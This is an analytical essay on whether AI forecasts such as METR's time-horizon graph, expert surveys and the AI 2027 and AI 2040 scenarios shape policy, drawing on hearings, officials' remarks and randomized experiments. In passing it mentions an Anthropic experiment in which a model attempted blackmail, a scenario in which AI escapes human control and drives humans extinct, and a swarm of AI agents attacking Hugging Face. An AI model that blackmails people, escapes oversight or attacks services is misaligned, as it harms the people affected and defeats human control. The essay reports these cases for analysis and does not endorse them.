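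Supporters of this argument compare the graph to Moore's law, as METR and the New York Times have also done. Intel co-founder Gordon Moore said in 2000 that the law had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because chip companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than the curve and so invested enough to keep up. If AI companies treat the time horizon as a target in the same way, METR is helping to cause the growth it measures.

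A METR researcher, giving a personal view, replied that AI companies already believe in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and are openly trying to achieve it. The public mostly does not believe in it, so people can learn from the published graph something the companies already know. The researcher accepts that the graph creates some hype but thinks the benefits are much larger, partly because METR also explains the results to policymakers and helps companies write safety policies.

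The researcher also described what would happen if the critics were right. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at long tasks, business customers would choose between models by time horizon, and leaked company plans would contain targets such as a 16-hour time horizon by the second quarter. The researcher does not see these things happening. Moore's law helped chip makers coordinate because they could plan the next generation of chips around it, which is much harder to do with a time horizon. METR has also tried to discourage a race by not publishing a ranking and not colouring the points on the graph by company.

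An employee of an AI company supported this reply, saying that the company cares about long tasks for its own reasons and that METR's benchmark "has nothing to do with it". But Roose's article gives the impression that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing to beat each other's scores. Both accounts could be true if companies like to advertise a high score but would have built the same model without the benchmark.

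Another commenter pointed out that METR published the graph in March 2025, so it cannot have affected the earlier models that produced the original trend. This is a sound argument against the idea that the graph created the trend, although the graph could still have helped to sustain or accelerate it. The same commenter compared AI progress to a law of physics that does not depend on anyone's will, which is less convincing because larger training runs happen only if somebody pays for them.

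The doubling times cannot show whether the graph affected AI progress. Time horizons have grown faster among models released since 2024 than over the whole period, but 2024 began more than a year before the graph came out. Companies have also made large gains in coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct answers. They had strong commercial reasons to use it regardless of METR's measurements.

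METR's defenders have the better case about AI companies, because the companies can test their own models before METR does. Investors, however, usually cannot see a company's internal tests, and Sequoia's essay shows that at least one major firm has used the graph to explain where it sees the best opportunity. Nobody has shown that Sequoia invested more as a result. *How to game the METR plot* gives anecdotal grounds for suspecting that the graph has affected large investments, but acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge from boardrooms.

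Government officials, like investors, lack access to companies' internal tests, so the graph is valuable to both groups for the same reason. The critics concede that this is the best argument against their view. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what officials do with the information, since a government that learned how fast AI was improving might regulate it or subsidise it.

### Expert surveys lose their caveats too

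Like a time horizon, a survey result can be hard to report accurately, because the answers may depend on how the question was worded. In 2022 AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, giving two versions of the question to different random groups. The median answer was 5% for future AI advances causing such an outcome and 10% for human inability to control AI causing it. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second figure should have been lower. The reversal suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording or on chance differences between the groups.

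In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that the survey had covered over 700 researchers and that half of them gave a 10% or greater chance of extinction or disempowerment. The 10% figure was the higher of the two results, and only 162 people had answered that version of the question. Although the article mentioned disempowerment, a reader could easily remember only extinction.

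The next survey, in 2023, could also be reported selectively. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A journalist could accurately write either that up to half of AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe or that most lean towards optimism.

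Researchers can also leave out a caveat before any journalist is involved. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced the first results from its monthly expert panel, including answers to a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute at first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

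The institute had instead asked the experts to predict what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. Critics objected that the closest match need not be a good one, since the panel might pick the rapid scenario even if AI still wrote mediocre novels. They also objected that a predicted share of a vote is not a probability. An expert who felt certain that the panel would split 23% for rapid, 28% for slow and 49% for moderate would answer "23%" for the rapid scenario while giving it almost no chance of coming first.

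The two numbers would be the same if the whole panel were sure to agree in 2030, because the expected vote for a scenario would equal the chance that everybody picked it. Such agreement is unlikely, given how much this panel disagrees.

The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report and announcement. The new sentence says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will judge the world to be closest to the rapid scenario. This is accurate but awkward, and a busy official or journalist would probably shorten it to "a 23% chance". An automatically generated summary beneath the announcement still uses that wording.

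### News coverage and policy citations

These examples don't show how often research that makes the news reaches policymakers. Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González (2024), in *Societal and scientific impact of policy research*, looked for a general pattern in 124,778 articles from 434 journals whose titles include "policy". They counted each article's citations in policy documents and its mentions in news stories, blogs, social media and Wikipedia. They then estimated how policy citations varied with each kind of mention, holding constant the other kinds and features such as funding and the journal's prestige.

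Ten more mentions in news stories or blogs were associated with 1.8 more policy citations in Overton and 0.4 more in Altmetric, which covers fewer policy documents. A hundred more social media mentions were associated with only 0.5 more policy citations in Overton. Academic citations had no significant relationship with policy citations in Overton after the researchers controlled for the other factors.

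The relationship with news was the strongest of those the researchers tested, but it was weak. An article one standard deviation above average in news and blog mentions had about a tenth of a standard deviation more policy citations. Most articles had few mentions or citations of any kind, so a handful of famous ones could have greatly affected the estimates. The researchers also combined news stories with blogs, including blogs by scientists, so the figure does not isolate the effect of journalism.

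According to the paper's abstract, news mentions make a policy citation more likely. The data cannot establish this, because journalists and officials may choose the same articles independently. Dorta-González and colleagues note that journalists usually pick the research they consider most relevant, and officials also need relevant research. An article on vaccines published during a pandemic would probably attract both reporters and health ministries, even if no ministry officials saw the news coverage.

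To see how large this effect could be, suppose that 200 of 1,000 articles are on urgent subjects, and that journalists cover half of those and 5% of the rest. Suppose also that officials pay no attention to the news, and cite 40% of the urgent articles and 5% of the others.

| | Articles | Cited in policy documents | Share cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered in the news | 140 | 42 | 30% |
| Not covered | 860 | 78 | 9% |

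Articles covered in the news are more than three times as likely to be cited in policy documents, although the coverage has no effect. The researchers controlled for each journal's general policy area, such as health or education, but the same journal can publish both urgent and routine articles.

The order of events is also uncertain. Dorta-González and colleagues assume that news stories come first and policy citations last, but they collected total counts in July 2023 and did not check the order for each article. A reporter may hear about a study because a government report cited it, in which case the policy citation led to the coverage.

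Coverage may matter more for AI forecasts than for these articles, because officials who do not visit the forecasters' websites depend on the press to learn about the forecasts. But its effect would be harder to isolate, since the release of a powerful model can prompt both news stories and legislators' questions.

Newspapers sometimes prepare a story and then drop it because of unrelated news, such as an election result or an earthquake. A fairer test would compare the studies in those stories with the studies in stories that ran. Journalists had judged both groups relevant, so if the studies in the dropped stories later received fewer policy citations, coverage would probably explain the difference.

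## What officials say about forecasts: the case of AI 2027

Officials sometimes confirm that a forecast reached the government by mentioning it in public. The best-known example in AI forecasting is from May 2025, when Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project had published seven weeks earlier. Much of the argument about the scenario's influence relies on this remark, which was a few sentences long. Admirers and critics both cite it as a sign of the scenario's importance in Washington, but they disagree about whether that influence was good or bad.

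### How the authors wrote the scenario

Five people wrote *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a forecaster at OpenAI and resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean had been a fellow at the think tank IAPS. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

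Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a full draft of AI 2027 one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on trend data, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies in a crisis. They invented the leading company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and assumed its competitors were three to nine months behind.

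In the story, OpenBrain uses AI to automate its own research, and progress accelerates. When signs appear that the AI cannot be trusted, the people in charge must choose between slowing down and racing on, with a Chinese project close behind. The race ending leads to human extinction. In the slowdown ending, humans keep control of AI, but a small group of people gains enormous power. The team wrote the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful one.

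The stated aim of AI 2027 was accurate prediction, not advice, but it was also meant to influence what people thought. It was written partly in the hope of starting a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", and it announced plans to give thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

The title of AI 2027 caused a misunderstanding about dates. In November 2025, AI 2027 added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely single year for AGI at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ a good deal. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 44% after that, with no later year above 12%. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, and AGI has a 72% chance of arriving after 2027. An official who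 remembered only the title would think the forecaster expected AGI in 2027.

### Vance's answer about a pause

Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, interviewed Kokotajlo before he interviewed Vance. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked Kokotajlo how fast the AI revolution was happening and whether AI would end up destroying humans. The Times published the interview on May 15 under a headline about total AI domination in 2027.

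The interview with Vance came out six days later. Douthat explains in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump’s most controversial policies* that the two met at the US Embassy to the Vatican while Vance was in Rome for the inaugural Mass of Pope Leo XIV. They began with Catholicism and politics and spent much of the conversation on immigration and the courts.

Vance said that he was worried about AI and had read the paper by Douthat's recent guest, although he had not listened to the podcast episode. He did not give the paper's title or say what he thought of its argument. Douthat then asked whether the US government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might be enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

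Some people who want AI to slow down saw this as a failure. They argued that if the scenario was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had not worked, because Vance immediately thought of the arms race. One critic considered the scenario counterproductive, arguing that policymakers who must choose between pausing and beating China will always reject the pause, so presenting them with that choice is likely to turn them against regulation altogether.

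Defenders of *AI 2027* replied that American policymakers did not need it to start thinking about a race, because they had been competing with China for more than a decade and usually saw AI as one more technology in which their country must lead, like drones. The vice president did not dismiss a pause, and his main doubt was whether China would pause too. To the defenders, he seemed to have understood the danger of losing control, and they considered this a remarkable achievement for a single piece of writing.

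The defenders are right about where the race came from. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Fortune, 2025). But they read too much into his openness to a pause. Douthat raised the idea, and "I don't know" is a natural answer for a politician avoiding a commitment. Vance's reasoning also resembles that of the characters who choose to race. He could have given the same answer whether he had read the scenario carefully or forgotten most of it.

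Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 9% chance that AI 2027 changed Vance's mind about a pause. She thinks he would have given this answer with 80% probability if it had, and with 70% probability if it hadn't. Hearing the answer should raise her estimate only to about 10%. The answer would be much more informative if Vance had ruled out a pause a month earlier.

### Did Washington build a policy on it?

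Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, attributes far more influence to the scenario, and objects to it. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, a response to news that Kokotajlo now expected AGI later than before, he argues that the United States has built its "entire national policy (such as it is)" around an idea with no sound analysis behind it. As far as he can tell, the White House takes its cues from popular podcasts, which embraced *AI 2027* and refused to let him rebut it.

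Marcus also thinks such scenarios are practically marketing for OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors who believe AGI is close will give them more money. If he is right, *AI 2027* had a large influence, but the opposite of the one its authors wanted.

His main evidence is that many of the scenario's talking points resemble Washington's. This is unconvincing because the US government restricted the export of advanced chips to China in 2022, and Vance gave his Paris speech before *AI 2027* was published. The idea that AGI was close did not start with the scenario either. Kokotajlo and colleagues note in its introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Congress also heard those predictions from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, whose *Testimony before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary* quotes all three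 executives. An official who planned for AGI during Trump's second term could have been relying entirely on the companies.

Marcus reports a reaction that might be better evidence than Vance's remark. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was apparently angry about the later dates and felt that forecasters had misled him. Officials don't usually gain by admitting they were fooled, so if Krishnan did say this, he had probably given the forecast some weight. But the administration wanted light regulation, so he may also have complained about the failed forecast to discredit whoever makes the next one. Or he may have been angry about the forecast's effect on other people without ever having believed it himself.

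The postponement was smaller than it sounded, because the median forecasts behind *AI 2027* had been later than 2027 from the beginning. Marcus wrote that even Kokotajlo now thought AGI would probably not arrive this decade. But in an interview recorded in July 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. That milestone is different from AGI, but it sets off the rapid acceleration in *AI 2027*. Any official who had dismissed the scenario because its dates had slipped would have had reason to reconsider it.

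### What members of Congress cited

Nobody mentioned *AI 2027* during the 100 minutes of *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), a hearing that the House Select Committee on the CCP held on June 25, twelve weeks after the scenario appeared. If the scenario had caught on in Congress, this hearing would have been a good place to find it. The committee studies strategic competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the "most AGI-serious Congressional discussion in history".

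Several people discussed ideas central to the scenario. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon conduct their own research and development, sometimes in ways that people could not control. He asked how the United States could use this ability while keeping it from China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, one of the three witnesses, answered that the danger starts when an AI can build its own successors. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country, including the United States, might lose control of an AI that the whole world would then have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

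They could have asked these questions without reading *AI 2027*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already told the committee that powerful AI could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, which is earlier than the scenario's authors expected AGI. Beall had described a race to superintelligence that humans might lose control of. He attributed the belief that it could come soon to "what people now call the San Francisco consensus", which names no particular source. Anyone who counts the scenario's ideas in the transcript as evidence of its influence may be measuring Anthropic's influence instead.

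Naming a source and relying on it are separate things, and this hearing has examples of people doing each without the other. Moran relied on the idea of automated research without saying where it came from. Other speakers named sources freely:

| Speaker | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Raja Krishnamoorthi | *The Matrix* | To illustrate AI that has escaped human control, before describing a planned bill on AGI safety |
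| Neal Dunn | An Anthropic experiment in which a model attempted blackmail | To ask whether people should worry |
| Ritchie Torres | An analysis by Politico | To argue against repealing tax credits for clean energy |
| Ro Khanna | Research by the economist Daron Acemoglu | To suggest that the tax code should favour hiring people over robots |
| Mark Beall | A report by two think tanks, one of them IAPS | To show how many restricted chips smugglers were getting into China |

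Krishnamoorthi played a film clip as a vivid way to make a point he already wanted to make. (According to thezvi, the clip wasn't from *The Matrix*.) Playing it doesn't show that the film changed his mind about AI. A politician who mentions a scenario could be doing so for the same reason.

Beall's figure was probably the most useful of these to those trying to pass a law. The report estimated that smugglers had moved 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in a year. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, had introduced a bill to track such chips, and when he asked Beall about smuggling, Beall cited the estimate again to support the bill. *AI 2027* has no comparable number supporting a pending bill. The Anthropic experiment also came up repeatedly, perhaps because it showed something a model had already done.

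If nobody mentions the scenario in a hearing, that is weak evidence that nobody there had read it. The spoken record does not include the witnesses' written statements or their later answers to questions such as Tokuda's, which are more likely to contain references. Members may also have reasons not to say who influenced them. Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked Clark how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, noting that members of its team had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and in the Biden administration. A colleague who had learned something from AI safety researchers might not mention it, to avoid similar questions.

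Three months later, the House Oversight Committee held its own hearing on the future of AI. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* (2025) used the hearing to show how much opinion had changed, saying that ten years earlier nobody in Washington would have taken seriously the idea that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2029. This change could be conceptual use of forecasting on a large scale, but it is hard to attribute to *AI 2027*, which had existed for only five months of those ten years. Officials had also tried ChatGPT and listened to company executives over the decade.

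### From prediction to recommendation

On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). *AI 2040* calls its plot "Plan A" because "it's a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would otherwise have built it in 2030.

Kokotajlo explained the plan's four principles in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Governments would buy time by preventing an explosion in AI's abilities. Companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models, which would help safety researchers and make abuses of power easier to spot. AI would spread widely, so that other companies and countries could catch up with the leaders. Progress would also be reversible. If the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built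 since it began, because otherwise everyone would start racing again with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before.

The plan addresses Vance's question about China. It estimates that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first devices for checking what those data centres were doing would cost less than $10 billion, and a secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up. Kokotajlo also argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He says Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so slowing American development would slow China's too.

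People in Washington raise the problem of China whenever someone proposes a pause, so the forecasters would have had to answer it even without Vance. Their answer therefore doesn't show that he influenced them.

They are not confident that governments will listen. They give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. One reader replied to the announcement that the plan assumes too much about politicians, who mostly regard AI and China as unrelated problems. The June 2025 hearing suggests otherwise, although a committee set up to study China is not a typical group of politicians. The reader also thought that if a government accepted the authors' view of the danger, it would probably take over the AI companies.

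Kokotajlo took some of these proposals to Congress on September 30, 2026. He told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, and then made two recommendations (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

The first was much greater transparency. About a thousand AI agents calling themselves the "Swarm" had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Kokotajlo said that there had been several such incidents. METR had been able to investigate only one of them, with six days on the premises. The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. According to estimates he cited, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of their computing power on AI research and development. He suggested reducing that share to, for example, 10%. The example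 in the July interview was a limit of 20%.

He also said that the US government should intervene. From this point on, the influence is direct, whether or not testimony counts as lobbying under the rules, because the forecaster is asking officials for a decision.

This should make Kokotajlo's influence easier to trace. A bill that limited research to 10% of a company's computing power would be much clearer evidence of his influence than a senator's general alarm about superintelligence. Even then, a senator could have taken the general idea from someone else, since by Kokotajlo's account Elon Musk and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". The forecasts may also lose some authority, because officials who dislike the recommendations now have a reason to suspect that the authors chose their numbers to support those recommendations.

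The invitation to testify shows that somebody on the subcommittee wanted senators to hear Kokotajlo, but not that they agreed with him. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post who had watched the whole hearing said that Hawley emphasised making companies clearly liable for harm, while Kokotajlo argued that liability was necessary but not sufficient. Hawley, the chairman, may have had his own remedy in mind and wanted a witness only to explain the danger.

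### The White House in September 2026

The administration's public position that month was very different from Kokotajlo's. President Trump dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe but adopted a term used by the people who give them, ordering "Super Intelligence" into official use. His choice of term can't be credited to *AI 2027*, because Sam Altman of OpenAI had been writing about superintelligence before the scenario came out, and Beall and Torres both used the word in the June 2025 hearing.

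Vance sounded more uneasy than Trump. He told a Christian podcaster, Bryce Crawford, that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI practices. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. Vance's unease, 16 months after he mentioned reading *AI 2027*, is weak evidence that the forecast had a lasting effect on him. According to Axios, he was concerned about people treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it. The danger in *AI 2027* is that AI escapes human control, and a person can easily worry about either problem without the other.

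It is also unclear how Vance's opinions might translate into policy, according to The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (June 2026). Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that he was not surprised by the lack of a plan for AI's effects on the workforce and that no country seemed to have one.

The government began to control the release of some AI models in 2026. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, it had no specific legal authority to do so and no definite thresholds for stepping in. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Researchers had been proposing more orderly arrangements for years, and if officials had been planning around *AI 2027*, they would presumably have had one ready. The improvised response suggests that they were reacting to the models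 themselves, although they may have believed the forecast and still failed to prepare.

### Why politicians name their sources

Vance's remark is good evidence that he had come across *AI 2027*. He said that he had read the paper but not heard the podcast, a distinction he would be less likely to make if he were bluffing. The remark is weaker evidence that he had paid close attention, because he described nothing in the scenario. It is almost no evidence of an effect on policy, since he did not connect the paper with any decision.

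He also had ordinary social reasons to mention it. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo days before, and a guest who has read the same thing as the host seems well informed and courteous. Politicians also cite studies to support bills they have already written, or blame forecasters for policies that have become embarrassing. They may avoid naming the source that persuaded them because their party distrusts it.

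After a politician mentions a source, other people repeat the mention. Rodriguez and Cox introduce *AI 2027* as a scenario that millions of people have read, including Vance, and Marcus mentions the vice president in his attack on it. Someone searching for signs of influence would count these separately, but both refer to Vance, and neither shows that he changed a decision. Anyone listing officials who take AI forecasts seriously should therefore trace each claim to the original remark and count Vance only once.

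An official's statement is much stronger evidence when it is specific and the official risks something by making it. The EU Council's announcement that its definition of AI followed the OECD's approach was specific. An American official could give similar evidence by describing the position they held before reading *AI 2027*, the decision they then changed, and the colleagues who had argued against them. Those colleagues could confirm or deny the account, and there might be a dated memo.

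## Experiments with legislators and the public

Researchers can better estimate how information affects people's views by randomly choosing who receives it and comparing those people with everyone else. The comparison helps because a vice president who has read a scenario, for example, cannot say what he would have thought without reading it. Researchers have run such experiments with American legislators, Brazilian mayors and members of the public, and some of the experiments were about AI.

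### What random assignment adds

Suppose a researcher lists 2,000 officials, picks 1,000 at random and sends them a forecast. The other 1,000, the control group, receive a message without it. Because the groups are chosen at random, they should be similar on average in party, seniority, prior worry about AI and everything else, including unrecorded traits. The control group therefore shows roughly what the first group would have done without the forecast (the counterfactual). If 36% of the officials who received the forecast later support a rule and 30% of the others do, the estimated effect is 6 points. Chance may explain part of that difference, and with groups of this size, the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 10 points.

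Random assignment lets researchers compare officials who received the research with officials who did not, which a citation count cannot do. It also avoids relying on officials' memories, since researchers observe what officials do and need not ask them why. The release of a powerful new model affects both groups equally. The measured effect accounts for substitutes, because it shrinks if many officials in the control group get a similar figure from a consultant.

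Some members of the control group may still read about the forecast in a newspaper, so the experiment estimates the effect of putting a forecast in front of an official, which may be much smaller than the effect of publishing it. It also estimates only an average effect. In the example, about 60 of the 360 officials who received the forecast and supported the rule did so because of the forecast, but there is no way to tell which 60.

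### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

The largest field experiment on AI information and officials took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the United States. Each office received one of six emails at random. A third of the emails told a story, a third gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails described only the think tank. Within each type, half emphasised economic and technological competition and half emphasised ethics. The competition story was about the rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

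All the emails invited legislators to a webinar that December. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The researchers were surprised that the two did about equally well, because people in AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise. Schiff and Schiff also found that the ethical and economic versions did equally well, whichever party the legislator belonged to.

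These percentages are relative to the control group. If 5% of control offices had engaged (an invented figure), a 28% increase would raise the rate to 6.4%, which is about 34 extra offices out of the 2,400 that received expert information. The comparison may also slightly overstate the effect of both treatments, because the control email linked to the think tank's website. A legislator might ignore its home page but open a fact sheet on AI without being any more interested in the subject.

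Offices in high-capacity legislatures, which have full-time staff and long sessions, engaged much more than others. Interest was also higher in states that had not yet legislated on AI. A forecasting group that wants to reach officials with little prior knowledge would do best in well-staffed legislatures that are new to the subject. It would struggle in low-capacity legislatures, where its figures might help most. Some of these meet for only a month a year, and their members probably have the fewest other sources of advice on AI.

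A chart of training compute resembles the expert information in this experiment, and *AI 2027* resembles the stories. The results suggest that neither form is much better at getting a legislator's attention. Clicks measure reach, so the results don't show whether offices learned anything from the fact sheet or whether legislators changed their votes.

Trials on other subjects suggest that personal stories can help get legislators' attention. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails about substance use. In the first two, legislators clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when the sender described a personal experience or a reason for studying the subject.

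The finding that party made no difference may also be out of date. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff describe early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan and examine what makes a new issue partisan. Legislators from the two parties might now respond quite differently to an email about competition with China.

### The same briefing from a lobbyist and a staffer

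Some experiments go beyond clicks and record the positions legislators take in public. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four such experiments in two state legislatures, including one that tested whether it matters who delivers the information.

That experiment took place in a southern state in 2016 and covered 81 members of the lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. An advocate, a disabled veteran with good contacts in the legislature, briefed some members in person. A staffer who worked for the legislature's veterans' caucus gave the same information to others. The researchers assigned the members and the bills at random, then checked which members cosponsored each bill by formally adding their names in support. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect, while the staffer's increased cosponsorship by about 4 percentage points.

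The raw difference for the staffer was more than 10 points, but the staffer's briefings had by chance covered more popular bills, and adjusting for this lowered the estimate. An earlier trial with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points, from a base of nearly 10%.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and that nonpartisan staff may be more credible. This is better evidence for the value of reaching legislators through their own staff than for the idea that Epoch AI's refusal to lobby could make its figures more persuasive. The staffer in the experiment was the legislators' colleague, while a visiting forecaster is an outsider, even if neutral. The experiment also compared only one advocate with one staffer, who may have differed in charm, skill or seniority.

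In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed information to legislators and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. The emails had no detectable effect in any of the three. In one, a trade association's president sent forecasts of the economic benefits that colleges would bring, and no legislator in either group tweeted. Because tweets were so rare, this result is weak evidence about the forecasts' influence, which might have changed some legislators' views without making any of them want to tweet.

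### Telling the public when AI will arrive

Forecasts could also influence policy through voters, by making them worried enough to demand action. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested part of this in March 2024. They randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" by a particular year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third, and that it could replace workers ranging from software engineers to nurses. The control group received no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and answered questions about their worries and the policies they wanted.

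Shorter timelines generally made no difference, according to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025). People who read a forecast of 2026 were not significantly more concerned about losing jobs than people who read a forecast of 2060. Nor were they more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read forecasts were more concerned about unemployment from technology than the control group, but their policy preferences were the same. The forecasts also did little to change when people expected jobs to disappear.

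The most distant date, 2060, caused the most worry. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 group was significantly more worried about job loss than the control group, perhaps because 2060 seemed more believable. This explanation may be right, but the pattern is weak evidence for it, because one group can reach statistical significance and another narrowly miss it when the two hardly differ.

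The experiment could also have missed small effects. A rough calculation suggests that, with about 610 people in each group, it would reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. If reading "2026" instead of "2060" raised support for retraining by 3 points, Menon and Zhang would probably not have detected it. They can rule out the large response to a single short text that some advocates of publicising short timelines might have hoped for.

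### Whether the 2024 result still holds

At the 131-day doubling time that METR measured for models released since 2023, AI time horizons would have grown about 200-fold between March 2024 and December 2026. The earliest date in the experiment has arrived. To repeat the experiment with the same intervals, researchers would need to replace 2026, 2030 and 2060 with 2028, 2032 and 2062.

The result has two possible explanations, with different implications for today. People may not have believed the early dates, in which case a forecast of 2028 might alarm readers who have since watched AI do things they thought impossible. Or they may have believed the dates without seeing why such dates would justify a basic income or a limit on automation, and more capable AI would not necessarily change that.

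There is some evidence for each explanation. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The public expected slower progress than the other two groups, so a forecast could still contain something they didn't already believe. But the combined groups in Menon and Zhang's experiment became more concerned without changing their policy preferences, which disbelief cannot fully explain.

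A forecast's subject may matter more than its date. Golin and Rauh told workers the probability of job loss in their own occupation, and this did change how much taxation and how many government handouts they wanted. It also made them more likely to say they would join a union, but not more likely to plan on retraining. Most of the effect came from workers who learned that their risk was higher than they had thought. A nurse may find "your job has a 40% chance of disappearing" easier to act on than "transformative AI will arrive in 2030", even if both come from the same research.

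Other research also suggests that people respond most to immediate concerns. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* describes experiments in which more than 10,000 people read different accounts of AI's dangers. Accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but participants remained more worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation.

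By 2026 the politics of AI had changed less than the technology. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, starting from the observation that AI had not become a strongly polarising issue. In May, Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* noted that AI was still not among Americans' 20 most important issues, although in January it had been rising faster than any other.

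Menon and Zhang's null result on policy support is more likely to still hold than their null result on worry. Short timelines are more plausible than they were in 2024, and people who find them plausible may worry more, but they would still have to connect that worry to a particular policy before supporting it. Repeating the experiment would cost little. Until someone does, an organisation that cites it as proof that the public ignores AI timelines is relying on opinions about much weaker technology.

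### An evening at Harvard

A more recent study reports large changes in opinion, but its design is much weaker. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He talked for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that training on human writing might help AI understand human values. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

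In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the answers that 89 of about 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

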